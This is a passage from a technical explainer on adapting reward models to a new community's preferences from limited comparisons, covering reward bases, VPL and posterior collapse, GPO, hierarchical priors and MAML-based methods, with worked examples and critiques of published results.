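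Signed weights let a method subtract one function from another. In this example, the closest it can get to the far community is −0.40 times the first function plus 0.98 times the second, which gives (0.38, 0.84, −0.16). Response A's chance falls to 38%, so the model ranks the pair correctly. But subtracting the first function also removes more than half the weight on thoroughness, which the community still values. Weighted sums of two functions can only reach a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights, and the far community lies outside it.

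A better basis solves the problem even with simplex weights. If some source users had disliked bluntness, the basis might have included a third function such as (0.9, 0.5, −1.0). Weights of about 0.10, 0.10 and 0.81 would then reproduce the far community's preferences. Basis functions can have negative coefficients on features, so simplex weights rule out a reversal only when no basis function contains one.

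The simplex also constrains how strong preferences can be. Suppose another community has the near community's tastes but its members disagree more, so its best shared weights are half as large, (0.45, 0.25, 0.25). No mix of the first two functions has a thoroughness weight below 0.8. The equal mix would still rank most pairs correctly but would be far too confident. Multiplying the reward by a positive number fitted on the local comparisons corrects this.

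The benefit of restricting the weights to the simplex is that they can't grow without limit, as those of an unpenalised head can. Signed weights need the same kind of penalty as a full head, centred on the average source user's weights. A community with 300 comparisons can use signed weights with a light penalty, but four comparisons from one person require much stricter constraints.

Signed weights also make the basis functions harder to interpret. A basis of R_1 and R_2 can express the same rewards as a basis of R_1 + R_2 and R_1 − R_2, so a single function need not match any quality a person could name, although Barreto and colleagues describe each learned feature as a criterion that people might use. To explain what a community values, the team should look at how the combined reward changes with length, formality and other measurable qualities.

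### How many functions, and whose preferences

The basis needs enough functions to capture real differences between people, but each added function gives the newcomer another weight to fit. With enough functions, each source user can have their own, and the basis stops capturing anything shared. Bose and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between 2 and 50 functions. Barreto and colleagues found that 32 functions worked well for users with 13 underlying likes and dislikes, and that with 32, accuracy barely fell when the users' tastes became more varied. The right number can exceed the number of qualities people care about, perhaps because the learned functions only approximate those qualities.

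The team can choose the number by rehearsing the adaptation on source data:

1. Set aside some whole source communities, or some source users if the data doesn't identify communities.
2. Learn a basis of each candidate size from everyone else.
3. For each held-out community, fit the weights on as many comparisons, from as many people, as the real target community will supply.
4. Measure the log-loss on other members of that community, and choose the smallest basis whose average loss is within one standard error of the best.

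A basis that works best with 300 comparisons may be too large for 30, so the amount of data used in testing needs to match the amount actually available. Holding out only some of each person's comparisons would lead to choosing too many functions, since every person tested would already have influenced the basis.

The choice of source users limits what the basis can express. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between training loss and true loss. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different person. As with local data, the reason is that one person's choices resemble each other. In their experiments, accuracy on new users also rose as they increased the number of source users from 20 to 100.

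A basis has to capture which preferences go together, so learning one requires at least two comparisons from each source user, and preferably more. With only one comparison per person, the data would look the same whether people who like blunt answers also like short ones or never do.

The source users should be varied as well as numerous. LoRe's loss weights each user equally, so a group that makes up 1% of the source users contributes 1% of the loss. When the number of reward functions is limited, refining the fit to the majority's preferences lowers the loss more than giving that group its own function. A team that expects an unusual target community should recruit extra source users from groups that might resemble it, or give those groups more weight in the loss. TL;DR's workers are a poor source for this purpose because they were trained on a rubric.

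Source users can be individuals even when the target is a community, because if each member's reward is a mix of the basis functions, so is the average of the members' rewards. The reward that best predicts a community's pooled choices will often be close to that average, though not exactly equal to it.

A team can go beyond the basis by fitting the community's weights first, then using the resulting head as the centre of the penalty and letting all 4,096 weights move away from it a little. If the basis suits the community, the second step will change very little. If the second step clearly improves the log-loss on held-out members, the community has preferences that the basis could not represent.

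## Inferring a latent code for the community from its comparisons

An encoder trained on many source users turns a new community's comparisons into a latent code, which the shared reward model takes as an extra input. Adapting to a new community therefore takes one pass through the encoder and no gradient steps, whereas fitting weights on a reward basis requires running an optimiser for each community.

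The encoder is fast because it has learned which patterns of choices go with which preferences. If source users who reject blunt answers usually like formal ones, it can infer a taste for formality from choices about bluntness. But its code may not be the one that best explains the new comparisons, because the encoder produces it without testing how well it fits them. A team can start from the encoder's code and adjust only that code by gradient descent on the local comparisons until the fit stops improving.

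### How Variational Preference Learning works

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, is the best-known method of this kind. A language model turns each prompt-response pair into an embedding, and a small network combines the two embeddings in each comparison into one vector. A self-attention layer then pools the vectors from all of a person's comparisons and outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation s_j for each entry j of the code. These define a Gaussian distribution q(c | D) over codes c given the comparisons D, which approximates the posterior that Bayes' rule would give.

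A second network takes a response's embedding and a code drawn from q and outputs a reward, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into probabilities. The code has to change how the network evaluates the response, because adding the same function g(c) to every score would not change any prediction. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026), which adapts VPL to data that stays with each user, nearly has this problem. Its formula adjusts the scores of options A and B by amounts that depend only on the code. As written, the formula could represent a tendency to pick the first option, but not a preference for any kind of answer.

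The encoder and the reward network train together. For each source user they maximise

E_q[log P(choice | c)] − β × KL(q(c | D) ‖ p(c)).

The first term is the log-probability of the user's choices, averaged over codes drawn from q. It rewards codes that help to predict what the user picks. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from a prior p(c), here a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every entry. For Gaussians it equals

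½ Σ (μ_j² + s_j² − 1 − ln s_j²).

The penalty is zero if the encoder ignores the comparisons and always outputs the prior. A code entry with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82 to the penalty. This keeps the encoder from memorising source users by giving each one a separate code.

With β = 1, the expression is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The "evidence" is the log-probability of the choices after averaging over every possible code, log ∫ P(choices | c) p(c) dc, which takes too much computation to evaluate. The bound comes from rewriting the integral as an average over q of P(choices | c) p(c) / q(c), because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The gap between the two is the KL divergence from q to the true posterior, so raising the bound also makes the encoder's approximation more accurate.

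The value of β matters because one code has to explain many choices. Suppose two equally common camps always choose opposite responses. A code that fully separates them has an average KL divergence of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Knowing the camp lowers the log-loss on one choice by at most the same amount. If the training loss included the full KL penalty for every choice, the code could never lower the total loss. A β well below 1 spreads the penalty over all of a person's choices.

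### The first tests

In 2024, Poddar and colleagues found no large preference dataset from people with openly different tastes, so they tested VPL on simulated users. For one test they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always chose the response that scored higher on one of these qualities. They removed pairs on which all the users agreed. In a second dataset, Pets, two types of user agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the middle two.

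| Dataset | Language model | Pooled reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types of user | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two types of user | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four types of user | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

No pooled reward can exceed 50% accuracy on pairs where two equally large camps disagree, so these gains mostly measure how well the encoder identifies a user's type. The language experiments also made that task easy, because they drew each user's two to eight comparisons from a fixed list of 100 (16 for Llama 2). A community's own comparisons would cover prompts the encoder was not trained on.

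In a more informative test, the researchers added noise by flipping a quarter of the labels that the encoder read. VPL still beat the pooled reward model, and longer lists of comparisons helped. With half the labels flipped, the comparisons carried no information about the user, and VPL did as well as the pooled model. The width of the encoder's Gaussian output is also useful because it measures the encoder's uncertainty. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions that would most reduce this uncertainty gave the same performance with half as many questions.

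### When the reward model ignores the code

The reward network can learn to predict choices from the text alone. Informative codes then no longer improve its predictions, so the KL penalty pulls every code back to the prior, and the system becomes an ordinary pooled reward model. This failure, known as posterior collapse, also occurs in other models with encoders. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report it in VPL and believe they are the first to identify it in preference learning.

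They reran VPL on their own versions of the UltraFeedback data, again with simulated users, and compared it with a remedy called SPL.

| Types of user | Language model | Pooled reward | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

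VPL gained almost nothing, compared with 25 points in the original test on two types. The data may partly explain the difference. The pooled model reached 62%, which suggests that this version of the data kept many pairs on which both types agree, leaving less for a code to improve.

Kim and Kim blame the collapse on noisy comparisons, which are hard to compress into a short code, and on a reward network that already sees the full text. The KL penalty can hardly be the main cause. On the four-type data, VPL collapsed at every penalty weight β they tried, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. At the middle value, even a KL divergence of 100 would add only 0.0003 to the loss.

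Kim and Kim detect collapse by counting active units, the entries of the code whose mean varies noticeably from one user to another. A count of zero proves that the code is empty, but a code can have many active units without being useful. On the two-type data at the middle β, 88% of the smaller model's entries were active, yet VPL only matched the pooled reward. The code may have recorded something irrelevant, such as the topics of the comparisons.

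Shuffling codes between groups tests usefulness directly:

1. Compute a code for each held-out source community from some of its members' comparisons.
2. Measure the log-loss on other members of the same community, using that code.
3. Give each community another community's code and measure the log-loss again.
4. Repeat with many random reassignments, and compare the average increase with its variation across communities.

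On the business-plan pair, a perfect model would have a log-loss of 0.59 in the near community with that community's own code and 0.97 with the far community's code. In the far community, swapping the codes would raise the loss from 0.61 to 0.99. If the code had collapsed, swapping would change neither loss. A small increase could also mean that the communities hardly differ, so the test needs some communities that are known to disagree.

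Kim and Kim use two related checks. The first replaces the code with random noise from the prior, which leaves a collapsed model's predictions unchanged. The second reverses every choice in a person's comparisons. On Pets, this changed the sign of the code's mean in a working VPL model but left it the same in a collapsed one. A team can run the reversal check on its own community's comparisons with little compute.

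SPL builds this symmetry into training with an extra loss term that pushes the codes of a person and of their imaginary opposite towards μ and −μ, with equal variances. A series of learned transformations then turns the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution, while keeping the parts of the encoder's output that change under reversal separate from those that don't. The resulting code rescales and shifts the text embedding, so that the reward network cannot easily bypass it.

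In the published ablation, on the four-type data with the 8B model, the symmetry loss mattered less than the method's name suggests. The transformations alone scored 59.1%. Adding the symmetry loss raised this to 62.1%, but adding the rescaling instead also gave 62.1%, and adding both gave 62.2%. The symmetry loss on its own did not prevent the latent code from collapsing.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports another failure of VPL, in which the encoder's means became undefined (NaN) in two simulated control environments. The paper labels this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical breakdown. It is easy to notice, whereas a collapsed code produces plausible scores. The paper's own methods also predicted unseen users' preferences more accurately than VPL did.

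### Whether VPL benefits from more comparisons

An encoder that can't make use of hundreds of comparisons is a poor choice for a community. Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with VPL and found that VPL barely improved with more examples from each new user. A collapsed code would produce this pattern, because a reward network that ignores the code also ignores whatever the extra comparisons add to it.

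Kim and Kim's results fit that explanation. On the four-type data with the 3B model, VPL scored 56.9% with two to four comparisons per user and 57.0% in the standard setting, which supplies more. SPL, whose code had not collapsed, rose from 58.1% to 61.6%. Poddar and colleagues found that VPL improved with longer lists, but they tested it on simulated users and familiar questions. Real users' preferences are harder to infer. When Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) reran VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (covered later under data needs), it scored only 5 to 8 points above guessing.

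The training procedure is another possible cause. An encoder trained only on lists of up to eight comparisons has not been trained to use 300. With exact Bayesian inference, the posterior would keep narrowing as evidence accumulated, but a neural network has to learn this from examples. The simplest remedy is to train the encoder on lists as long as the target community's.

A team that can't retrain the encoder could split its comparisons into batches of eight and combine the results. If batch b gives a mean m_b and variance s_b² for one entry of the code, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives

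precision = 1 + Σ (1/s_b² − 1), and mean = Σ (m_b/s_b²) / precision,

where precision is one over the variance. The subtraction stops the prior from counting once per batch. If each batch has a variance of 0.8, one batch leaves a standard deviation of 0.89, and 37 batches leave 0.31. This assumes that every batch is independent evidence about one shared code, so it overstates the certainty if members differ from one another.

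### Predicting a group's answers from its earlier ones

Some encoders never produce an explicit code. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a small transformer (GPO) that reads a group's known preferences and predicts its preferences on new items. Let x_i be the embedding of a question and one possible answer, and y_i the share of the group that chose this answer. Training repeatedly picks a source group, reveals a random number m of its examples, and maximises

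Σ_{i>m} log p(y_i | x_i, (x_1, y_1), …, (x_m, y_m)).

The transformer receives no information about the order of the examples, so rearranging them cannot change its predictions. Each new item attends to the revealed examples but not to other new items. Since the predictions draw on all the examples directly, the model doesn't have to compress everything about the group into a single short vector. During training, the number of revealed examples varied between 10 and 100 to prepare the model for lists of different lengths.

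Unlike most studies in this literature, Zhao and colleagues' study tested GPO on groups. One dataset contains the answers of 22 US demographic groups to 500 survey questions, and the other covers 14 countries and 2,554 questions. They trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, using 15 context examples with embeddings from a 7-billion-parameter model and 20 with embeddings from a 13-billion-parameter model. GPO's predicted answer shares were closer to the real shares than those of the next-best method, by an average of 7.1% for US groups and 8.4% for countries. Training a separate reward model for each group on the same few examples worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning.

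Fifteen examples here contain far more information than fifteen comparisons, because each share summarises many people's answers. If 400 members answered each question, each share has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, and the 15 questions represent 6,000 individual judgements. A community with 300 comparisons cannot supply that much information.

Two features of the experiment also favour GPO. The US groups overlap, since the same respondent may be a woman, a Southerner and a Protestant, so people in a held-out group could also have contributed to the training groups. The baselines also don't include the training groups' average answer, which would show how much of what GPO learned was specific to the held-out group rather than true of survey respondents in general. The country groups don't overlap, and GPO's predictions for Nigeria improved with fewer than ten examples,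 which is better evidence that it adapts.

Averaging the embeddings of all tokens worked better than using only the last token's embedding (scores of 0.946 and 0.903, where 1 is a perfect match). Giving the model a description of the group lowered its score from 0.946 to 0.926, probably because it was trained on too few groups to learn what the descriptions mean.

Zhao and colleagues outline a version of GPO for choices between two responses but don't test it. Each example would contain a pair of responses, and the model would predict the winner of a new pair. To choose among several responses, it would compare them all and pick the one with the highest win rate. Unlike a reward model, it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

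### A limit on adapting from choices alone

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that one simple encoder cannot adapt correctly to every new person from binary choices, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that each person's reward is a weighted sum w · φ of known features. The encoder is a single layer of linear attention (a simplified transformer layer) with only one trainable matrix, U.

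This layer reduces a person's comparisons to one vector, the average z̄ of the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses. For a new pair with feature difference Δ, it predicts a lead of z̄ · UΔ. The true lead is w · Δ, so the prediction is right on every pair only if Uᵀz̄ = w. With unlimited comparisons, z̄ approaches

E[tanh(w · Δ / 2) Δ].

The tanh function flattens out as its input grows, so z̄ is a curved function of w. A fixed matrix can only stretch and rotate z̄, so it cannot straighten the curve for every w.

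The proof needs only one feature, on which the two responses always differ by 1. Then z̄ approaches tanh(w/2), which never exceeds 1, and the predicted lead never exceeds U. The model therefore predicts the wrong probability for anyone whose true lead is larger than U. (The published proof misplaces a factor of two when it bounds U, but the conclusion still holds.) In the paper's example, training users' probabilities of choosing a given response are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the best U about 2.6.

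| True lead | True probability | Predicted lead | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.64 | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.98 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.51 | 92% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.59 | 93% |

The layer still predicts every winner correctly, so its preference accuracy does not drop. With several features, it can get the ranking wrong too, because the flattening shrinks large weights relative to small ones. Weights of 4 and 1 might come out as 2.5 and 1.2. If a response is ahead by 1 on the first feature and behind by 3 on the second, its true lead is 1, but the predicted lead is −1.1.

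Sun and colleagues' theorem shows that one linear-attention layer fails on some distributions of people and pairs, although the data contain the information that the layer misses. It doesn't support their much broader conclusion that binary choices make adaptation impossible even for expressive transformers. In the one-feature example, w equals ln((1 + z̄)/(1 − z̄)), which a nonlinear network could compute. Ordinary logistic regression also recovers the weights from enough varied comparisons, so the theorem doesn't limit refitting a head.

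Their experiments suggest that larger transformers often fail to learn the nonlinear step. They trained GPT-2 on simulated people from two clusters. Its accuracy was 92.5% for new people from those clusters and 69.4% for people from a third. This result comes from one training set, and a wider range of source users might improve accuracy on the third cluster.

The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, plus noise, until it reaches one of two thresholds. Strong preferences therefore lead to faster decisions. If a choice counts as +1 or −1, the model implies

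difference in reward = ½ × average choice / average response time.

The ratio is proportional to the reward difference, so even a linear layer can use it. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy rose to 87.5% on the unfamiliar cluster and fell slightly to 90.5% on the familiar ones. In data from 42 real people choosing between two snacks, accuracy for a new group with 16 examples rose from 63.1% to 70.5%.

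The remedy is hard to apply to text because a member who takes two minutes to compare long answers has probably spent most of that time reading. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that response times can be difficult to collect reliably. Their theory averages each choice and time over several people with the same preferences. A team that can get such repeated judgements can calculate the reward difference more simply, without response times. If a share p chooses A, the difference under the Bradley-Terry model is ln(p/(1 − p)).

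### Communities whose members disagree

VPL's encoder is trained on lists that each come from one person. A list that combines comparisons from a hundred members can contain opposite choices on similar pairs. The encoder may treat these contradictions as one person's mistakes and output a code close to the prior. If a community were split evenly on everything, its list would look like those in the noise test with half the labels flipped, and the community would get the pooled model. Training on lists that combine comparisons from whole source communities, as GPO does with survey shares, would at least give the encoder examples of such input.

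A wide Gaussian doesn't solve the problem, because its width represents uncertainty about a single code and should shrink as comparisons accumulate, while the spread of members' preferences stays the same. SPL's more flexible distribution also describes one person's code.

Suppose 60% of a community likes directness, with a weight of 1, and 40% dislikes it, with a weight of −1. When A is more direct by 1, 55% of members choose it. When A is more direct by 5, the share rises only to 60%, because nearly all members now choose according to their own preference. A single reward fitted to the first pair gives every member the same mild preference for directness, a weight of 0.19, and so predicts that 72% will choose A in the second.

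A mixture gives each camp its own code and averages the camps' predicted probabilities, weighted by their shares of the community. With the right codes and shares, the averages are 55% and 60%. The *Federated* paper's Gumbel-Softmax prior is related, since Gumbel-Softmax is a way to train a network that must choose among a few categories.

Fitting a mixture, like learning a basis, takes several comparisons from each person, including some on disputed pairs. If members side with their camp 80% of the time and the camps are equally common, a member's choices on three disputed pairs identify their camp correctly 90% of the time. Asking a hundred people for three comparisons each can therefore be enough, but only if most of the three concern the dispute. The team should keep the mixture if, given a new member's first one or two choices, it predicts their later choices better than a single code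 does.

Training a language model usually requires a single score, which even an accurate mixture doesn't produce. If the system can ask each user a few questions, it can use the code for that user's camp. If everyone has to share one model, someone must decide how to combine the camps' rewards. When the community has no real split, a single code is simpler and takes less data to estimate.

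## Learning a prior or starting point from many source communities

The penalty on the reward head pulls every weight equally hard towards the source head, because the team doesn't know which weights usually differ between communities. The team can learn this from several other communities' comparisons, and can estimate where a new community's head probably lies and how far it is likely to be from the average.

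### A prior estimated from other communities

Hierarchical Bayes treats each community's head as a draw from a shared distribution, usually a Gaussian:

w_c ~ N(m, S).

Here m is the average head across communities. The covariance matrix S records how much each weight varies between communities and which weights vary together. The target community's head is then the w that minimises

Σ −log σ(w · z_i) + ½ (w − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (w − m).

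Setting m to the source head and S to τ² times the identity matrix gives the ordinary penalised head. A learned S instead penalises a weight lightly if communities often disagree about it and heavily if they rarely do.

To estimate S, the team can fit a head to each source community, measure how much the fitted weights vary, and subtract the variance due to estimation error. Suppose the fitted weights on directness have a standard deviation of 0.35 across communities, and each has a standard error of 0.18. The real variance is about 0.35² − 0.18² = 0.09, so the real standard deviation is about 0.30. Separate fits work for a few dozen weights, such as those on the leading principal directions. With 4,096 weights they are too unstable, so the team has to alternate between estimating the heads using the current prior and estimating the prior from the current heads and their remaining uncertainty.

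The covariances let the team learn about qualities that the local comparisons didn't test. Suppose the weights on directness and formality both have standard deviations of 0.3 and a correlation of −0.8, so communities that care less for directness usually care more for formality. In the business-plan example, 100 comparisons lowered the near community's fitted weight on directness by 0.24, from 0.8 to 0.56. None of them tested formality, but this prior would also raise the weight on formality by 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19, from 0.2 to 0.39, which is most of the way to the true value of 0.5.

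### Why communities matter more than comparisons

More comparisons from a source community improve the estimate of that community's head, but not the estimate of how heads vary across communities. Even if the team knew the heads of 20 communities perfectly, it would still have only 20 draws from the distribution of heads.

For a single weight, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is

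√(2/(C − 1)) × (v + e)/v,

where C is the number of communities, v is the true variance between communities and e is the error variance of each community's estimate. The formula assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution and that e is known. With v = 0.09 and 0.45 units of information per comparison, as in the business-plan example, it gives these results:

| Source communities | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Relative error of the variance |
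|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 35% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| 200 | 30 | 6,000 | 18% |
| 200 | 300 | 60,000 | 11% |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same 20 communities barely helps. Spreading the original 6,000 over 200 communities almost halves the error.

The shortage is much worse for a full covariance matrix, which has 8.4 million separate entries for 4,096 weights. Twenty heads vary around their average in at most 19 directions. A prior that used their covariance unchanged would allow no variation in the other 4,077 directions, so no amount of local data could move the target's head in those directions.

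A practical compromise is S = UUᵀ + τ²I, where the few columns of U describe the main ways communities differ and τ allows a small departure in any direction. Setting τ = 0 gives a reward basis with signed weights, which is an extreme prior because the target's head can then only be the average plus a weighted sum of the columns.

A team with few source communities might learn the prior from individual users instead, since datasets such as PRISM contain many more users than communities. But individuals vary more than communities do, because a community's head averages over its members. If half of the variance in a weight lies between members of the same community, a prior learned from individuals has twice the variance that a community's prior should have. The team can keep the directions of variation it learned from individuals and set the prior's overall width by testing on the communities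 it has.

### MAML's two loops

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine proposed in 2017, looks for a single starting point instead of a distribution. A good starting point is one from which a few gradient steps on a new community's comparisons produce an accurate model. Training repeats two steps:

1. In the inner loop, take a source community and split its comparisons into a support set and a query set. Starting from the shared parameters w₀, take one or a few gradient steps on the support set. A single step gives w_i = w₀ − α∇L_i(w₀), where α is the inner learning rate.
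2. In the outer loop, measure the loss of w_i on the query set. Average this over a batch of communities, and change w₀ in the direction that lowers the average.

The query set contains comparisons that the inner loop hasn't used, so a starting point that merely makes memorisation easy does not score well.

The gradient for the outer loop follows from the chain rule:

(I − α∇²L_i(w₀)) ∇L_i(w_i).

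The bracket describes how the adapted parameters change when the starting point changes. It contains second derivatives, which take extra memory and time to compute for a large model. The first-order shortcut drops the bracket and applies the gradient at w_i directly to w₀. When α is small, the bracket is close to the identity matrix, so dropping it changes the update only slightly.

A one-weight example shows how the result differs from pooled training. Suppose community i's loss is roughly (h_i/2)(w − w_i*)², where w_i* is its best weight and h_i measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. One inner step covers a fraction αh_i of the distance to w_i*. Each training method puts the starting point at a weighted average of the communities' best weights, and the methods differ only in how much each community counts. The last column gives the result for two communities with best weights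 of 0.8 and −0.7, h values of 1 and 0.25, and α = 0.5.

| Training | How much community i counts | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | h_i | 0.50 |
| First-order MAML | h_i(1 − αh_i) | 0.34 |
| Full MAML | h_i(1 − αh_i)² | 0.15 |

MAML starts closer to the second community because a step there covers only an eighth of the distance, compared with half for the first. If the h values are equal, all three methods start from the plain average. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the h values often differ because the loss is flatter where preferences are strong. Pooled training can therefore give too little weight to communities with strong views, which MAML partly corrects.

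### The prior hidden in a starting point

Taking only a few gradient steps acts much like a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point, as it does when an adapter stops training early. For t small steps at learning rate η on the summed loss, the prior's variance is about ηt. MAML learns the prior's centre, but the team still chooses its width through the learning rate and the number of steps. With plain gradient descent, the width is also the same in every direction, whereas hierarchical Bayes can learn a different width for each direction.

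If the software averages the loss over comparisons, taking a fixed number of steps from w₀ also differs from using a real prior. The steps move the fit about as far for a community with 5 comparisons as for one with 300, whereas a real prior has less influence as evidence accumulates. A team with 300 comparisons can avoid this by adding an explicit penalty centred on w₀ and fitting the head to convergence. The shrinkage formula for the penalised head then applies, with w₀ in place of the source head.

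In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) were among the first to use MAML for reward models, working with simulated robot arms. They learned a starting point from ten earlier tasks and adapted it to six new ones, such as opening a door or closing a window. Their method generally matched an earlier one that learned each task from scratch, while using a twentieth as many comparisons. The earlier method needed up to 50,000 comparisons for some tasks, so a twentieth could still be 2,500. In the main test, a program made the choices using the task's true reward.

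Whenever new comparisons arrived, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to its starting point and refitted it on everything collected so far, which worked better than continuing from the previous fit. This approach is useful to any team that collects comparisons in rounds.

### Meta Reward Modeling

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines MAML with a reward basis for individual users. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses only two basis functions, which take frozen features from an existing reward model as input. The inner loop updates only the user's two weights, in a single step. The outer loop updates both the starting weights and the basis functions.

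During training, a tenth of each source user's comparisons form the support set and the rest form the query set. For a PRISM participant, a tenth is often about one comparison, so the inner loop simulates adaptation from less data than a new participant supplies. A team adapting to communities should put as many comparisons in the support set as it expects to get from the target community.

The outer loop also gives extra weight to users whom the adapted model predicts badly. If L_i is a user's query loss, the method multiplies it by

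σ((L_i − q)/γ),

where q is a threshold that a chosen share of the users in the batch exceed. Cai and colleagues set that share to one half and γ to 0.5, and they use batches of two users. With losses of 0.9 and 0.5 and a threshold halfway between them, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, which is a mild preference for the harder user. A high loss may mean that someone has unusual tastes or that they chose inconsistently, and the formula treats both alike. Extra weight on the inconsistent users adds only noise.

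To see what each part contributes, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the accuracies on PRISM participants whom the model had not seen in training, averaged over 20 random splits:

| Version | All new participants | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 51.4% |
| No extra weight on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% | 43.5% | 52.7% |
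| One small network instead of a basis | 63.8% | 37.2% | 42.8% | 52.5% |

Removing meta-learning lowers the score the most, by 1.8 points. But that version fits each user's weights independently, and it does worse than a pooled refit that ignores who the users are (64.2%). The ablation therefore mainly shows that separate fits on so little data are poor. The full method scores 0.7 points higher than the pooled refit.

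Even that gain may have little to do with adaptation. With a single basis function, a user's weight can only rescale the reward, which changes no rankings unless the weight is negative. Cai and colleagues report that adding a second function brought only a slight improvement and that using more than two brought no noticeable gain, so most of the accuracy must come from the shared reward.

The size of the inner step suggests the same thing. The researchers used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM, and Adam's first step normally changes each weight by about the learning rate. If Adam starts afresh for each user, that step moves a margin by 0.1 only when the two responses' basis scores differ by a total of about 100. Some adaptation does seem to happen, because accuracy on new users rose steadily as they supplied more examples. The ablations don't include the most direct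 check, scoring new users with the starting weights unchanged.

### Are the worst users really hard to predict?

Accuracy for the worst tenth of participants is 37.9%, which is below chance. The model may get these people's preferences backwards, but the low figure could also be due to noise. Someone with few test comparisons can easily get a low score by luck, and selecting the lowest scores picks out these cases.

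If true accuracy were 65% for every participant and each had ten test comparisons, chance alone would produce an average accuracy of 37% for the worst tenth, 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. These figures are very close to those in the table. The match may be a coincidence, because Cai and colleagues report the number of dialogues per participant but not the number of test comparisons. Still, the results do not prove that a tenth of PRISM's participants have unusual preferences. A better test would rank participants on half of their test comparisons and measure accuracy on the other half. Chance would hardly affect the results for whole communities with hundreds of test comparisons each.

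Giving hard users extra weight raised accuracy in the worst tenth by 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of almost a point across splits. But when the threshold let only the hardest tenth of each batch through, overall accuracy fell, and accuracy for the worst tenth and fifth was lower than with more moderate settings.

Some of these comparisons are probably noisy. As γ approaches zero, the smooth weighting turns into a filter that drops the easier users, so the two should perform almost identically. Cai and colleagues found that the filter did better. They attribute this to a tiny γ rescaling the easy users' losses instead of discarding them, but under their formula a tiny γ multiplies those losses by almost zero.

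### Treating languages as communities

Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) applied MAML to languages in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*. In most of their experiments, they learned a starting point from four Romance languages and adapted it to another language with as few as 100 comparisons. They tested a Gemma model with 270 million parameters and a BLOOM model with 7.1 billion.

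The study has two versions of the method. One meta-trains a reward model, adapts it to the target language and uses it in reinforcement learning. The other uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both use the first-order shortcut. The multitask baseline sets the inner learning rate to zero, which makes it ordinary pooled training on the same source languages. It then adapts to the same target comparisons. Another baseline uses only the target comparisons.

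Most of the comparisons come from the Okapi dataset, in which ChatGPT, rather than speakers of these languages, ranked the responses. *Okapi* (2023) reports that ChatGPT also translated the English instructions into 26 languages. According to the project's page, *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*, ChatGPT translated the instructions and responses into English before ranking them. The rankings in every language therefore reflect ChatGPT's preferences, so the experiment tests whether a model can transfer those preferences to text in a new language, not whether it can learn what a new community likes.

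The evaluation has the same limitation. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the entire preference dataset to act as judges, then counted how often a judge scored an adapted model's response above the original, untrained model's on 1,000 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement, and a high win rate means that a judge trained to predict ChatGPT's rankings usually preferred the adapted model's responses.

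### What happened with 100 comparisons

The paper's main text concentrates on DPO, and most of the reward-model results are in the appendix. These are the win rates of the small language model after reinforcement learning with reward models adapted on 100 target comparisons:

| Target language | MAML | Multitask | Target comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.2% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| Catalan | 63.3% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
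| Romanian | 85.2% | 63.4% | 60.3% |
| Arabic | 76.9% | 59.3% | 50.7% |
| Slovak | 77.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Indonesian | 82.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |

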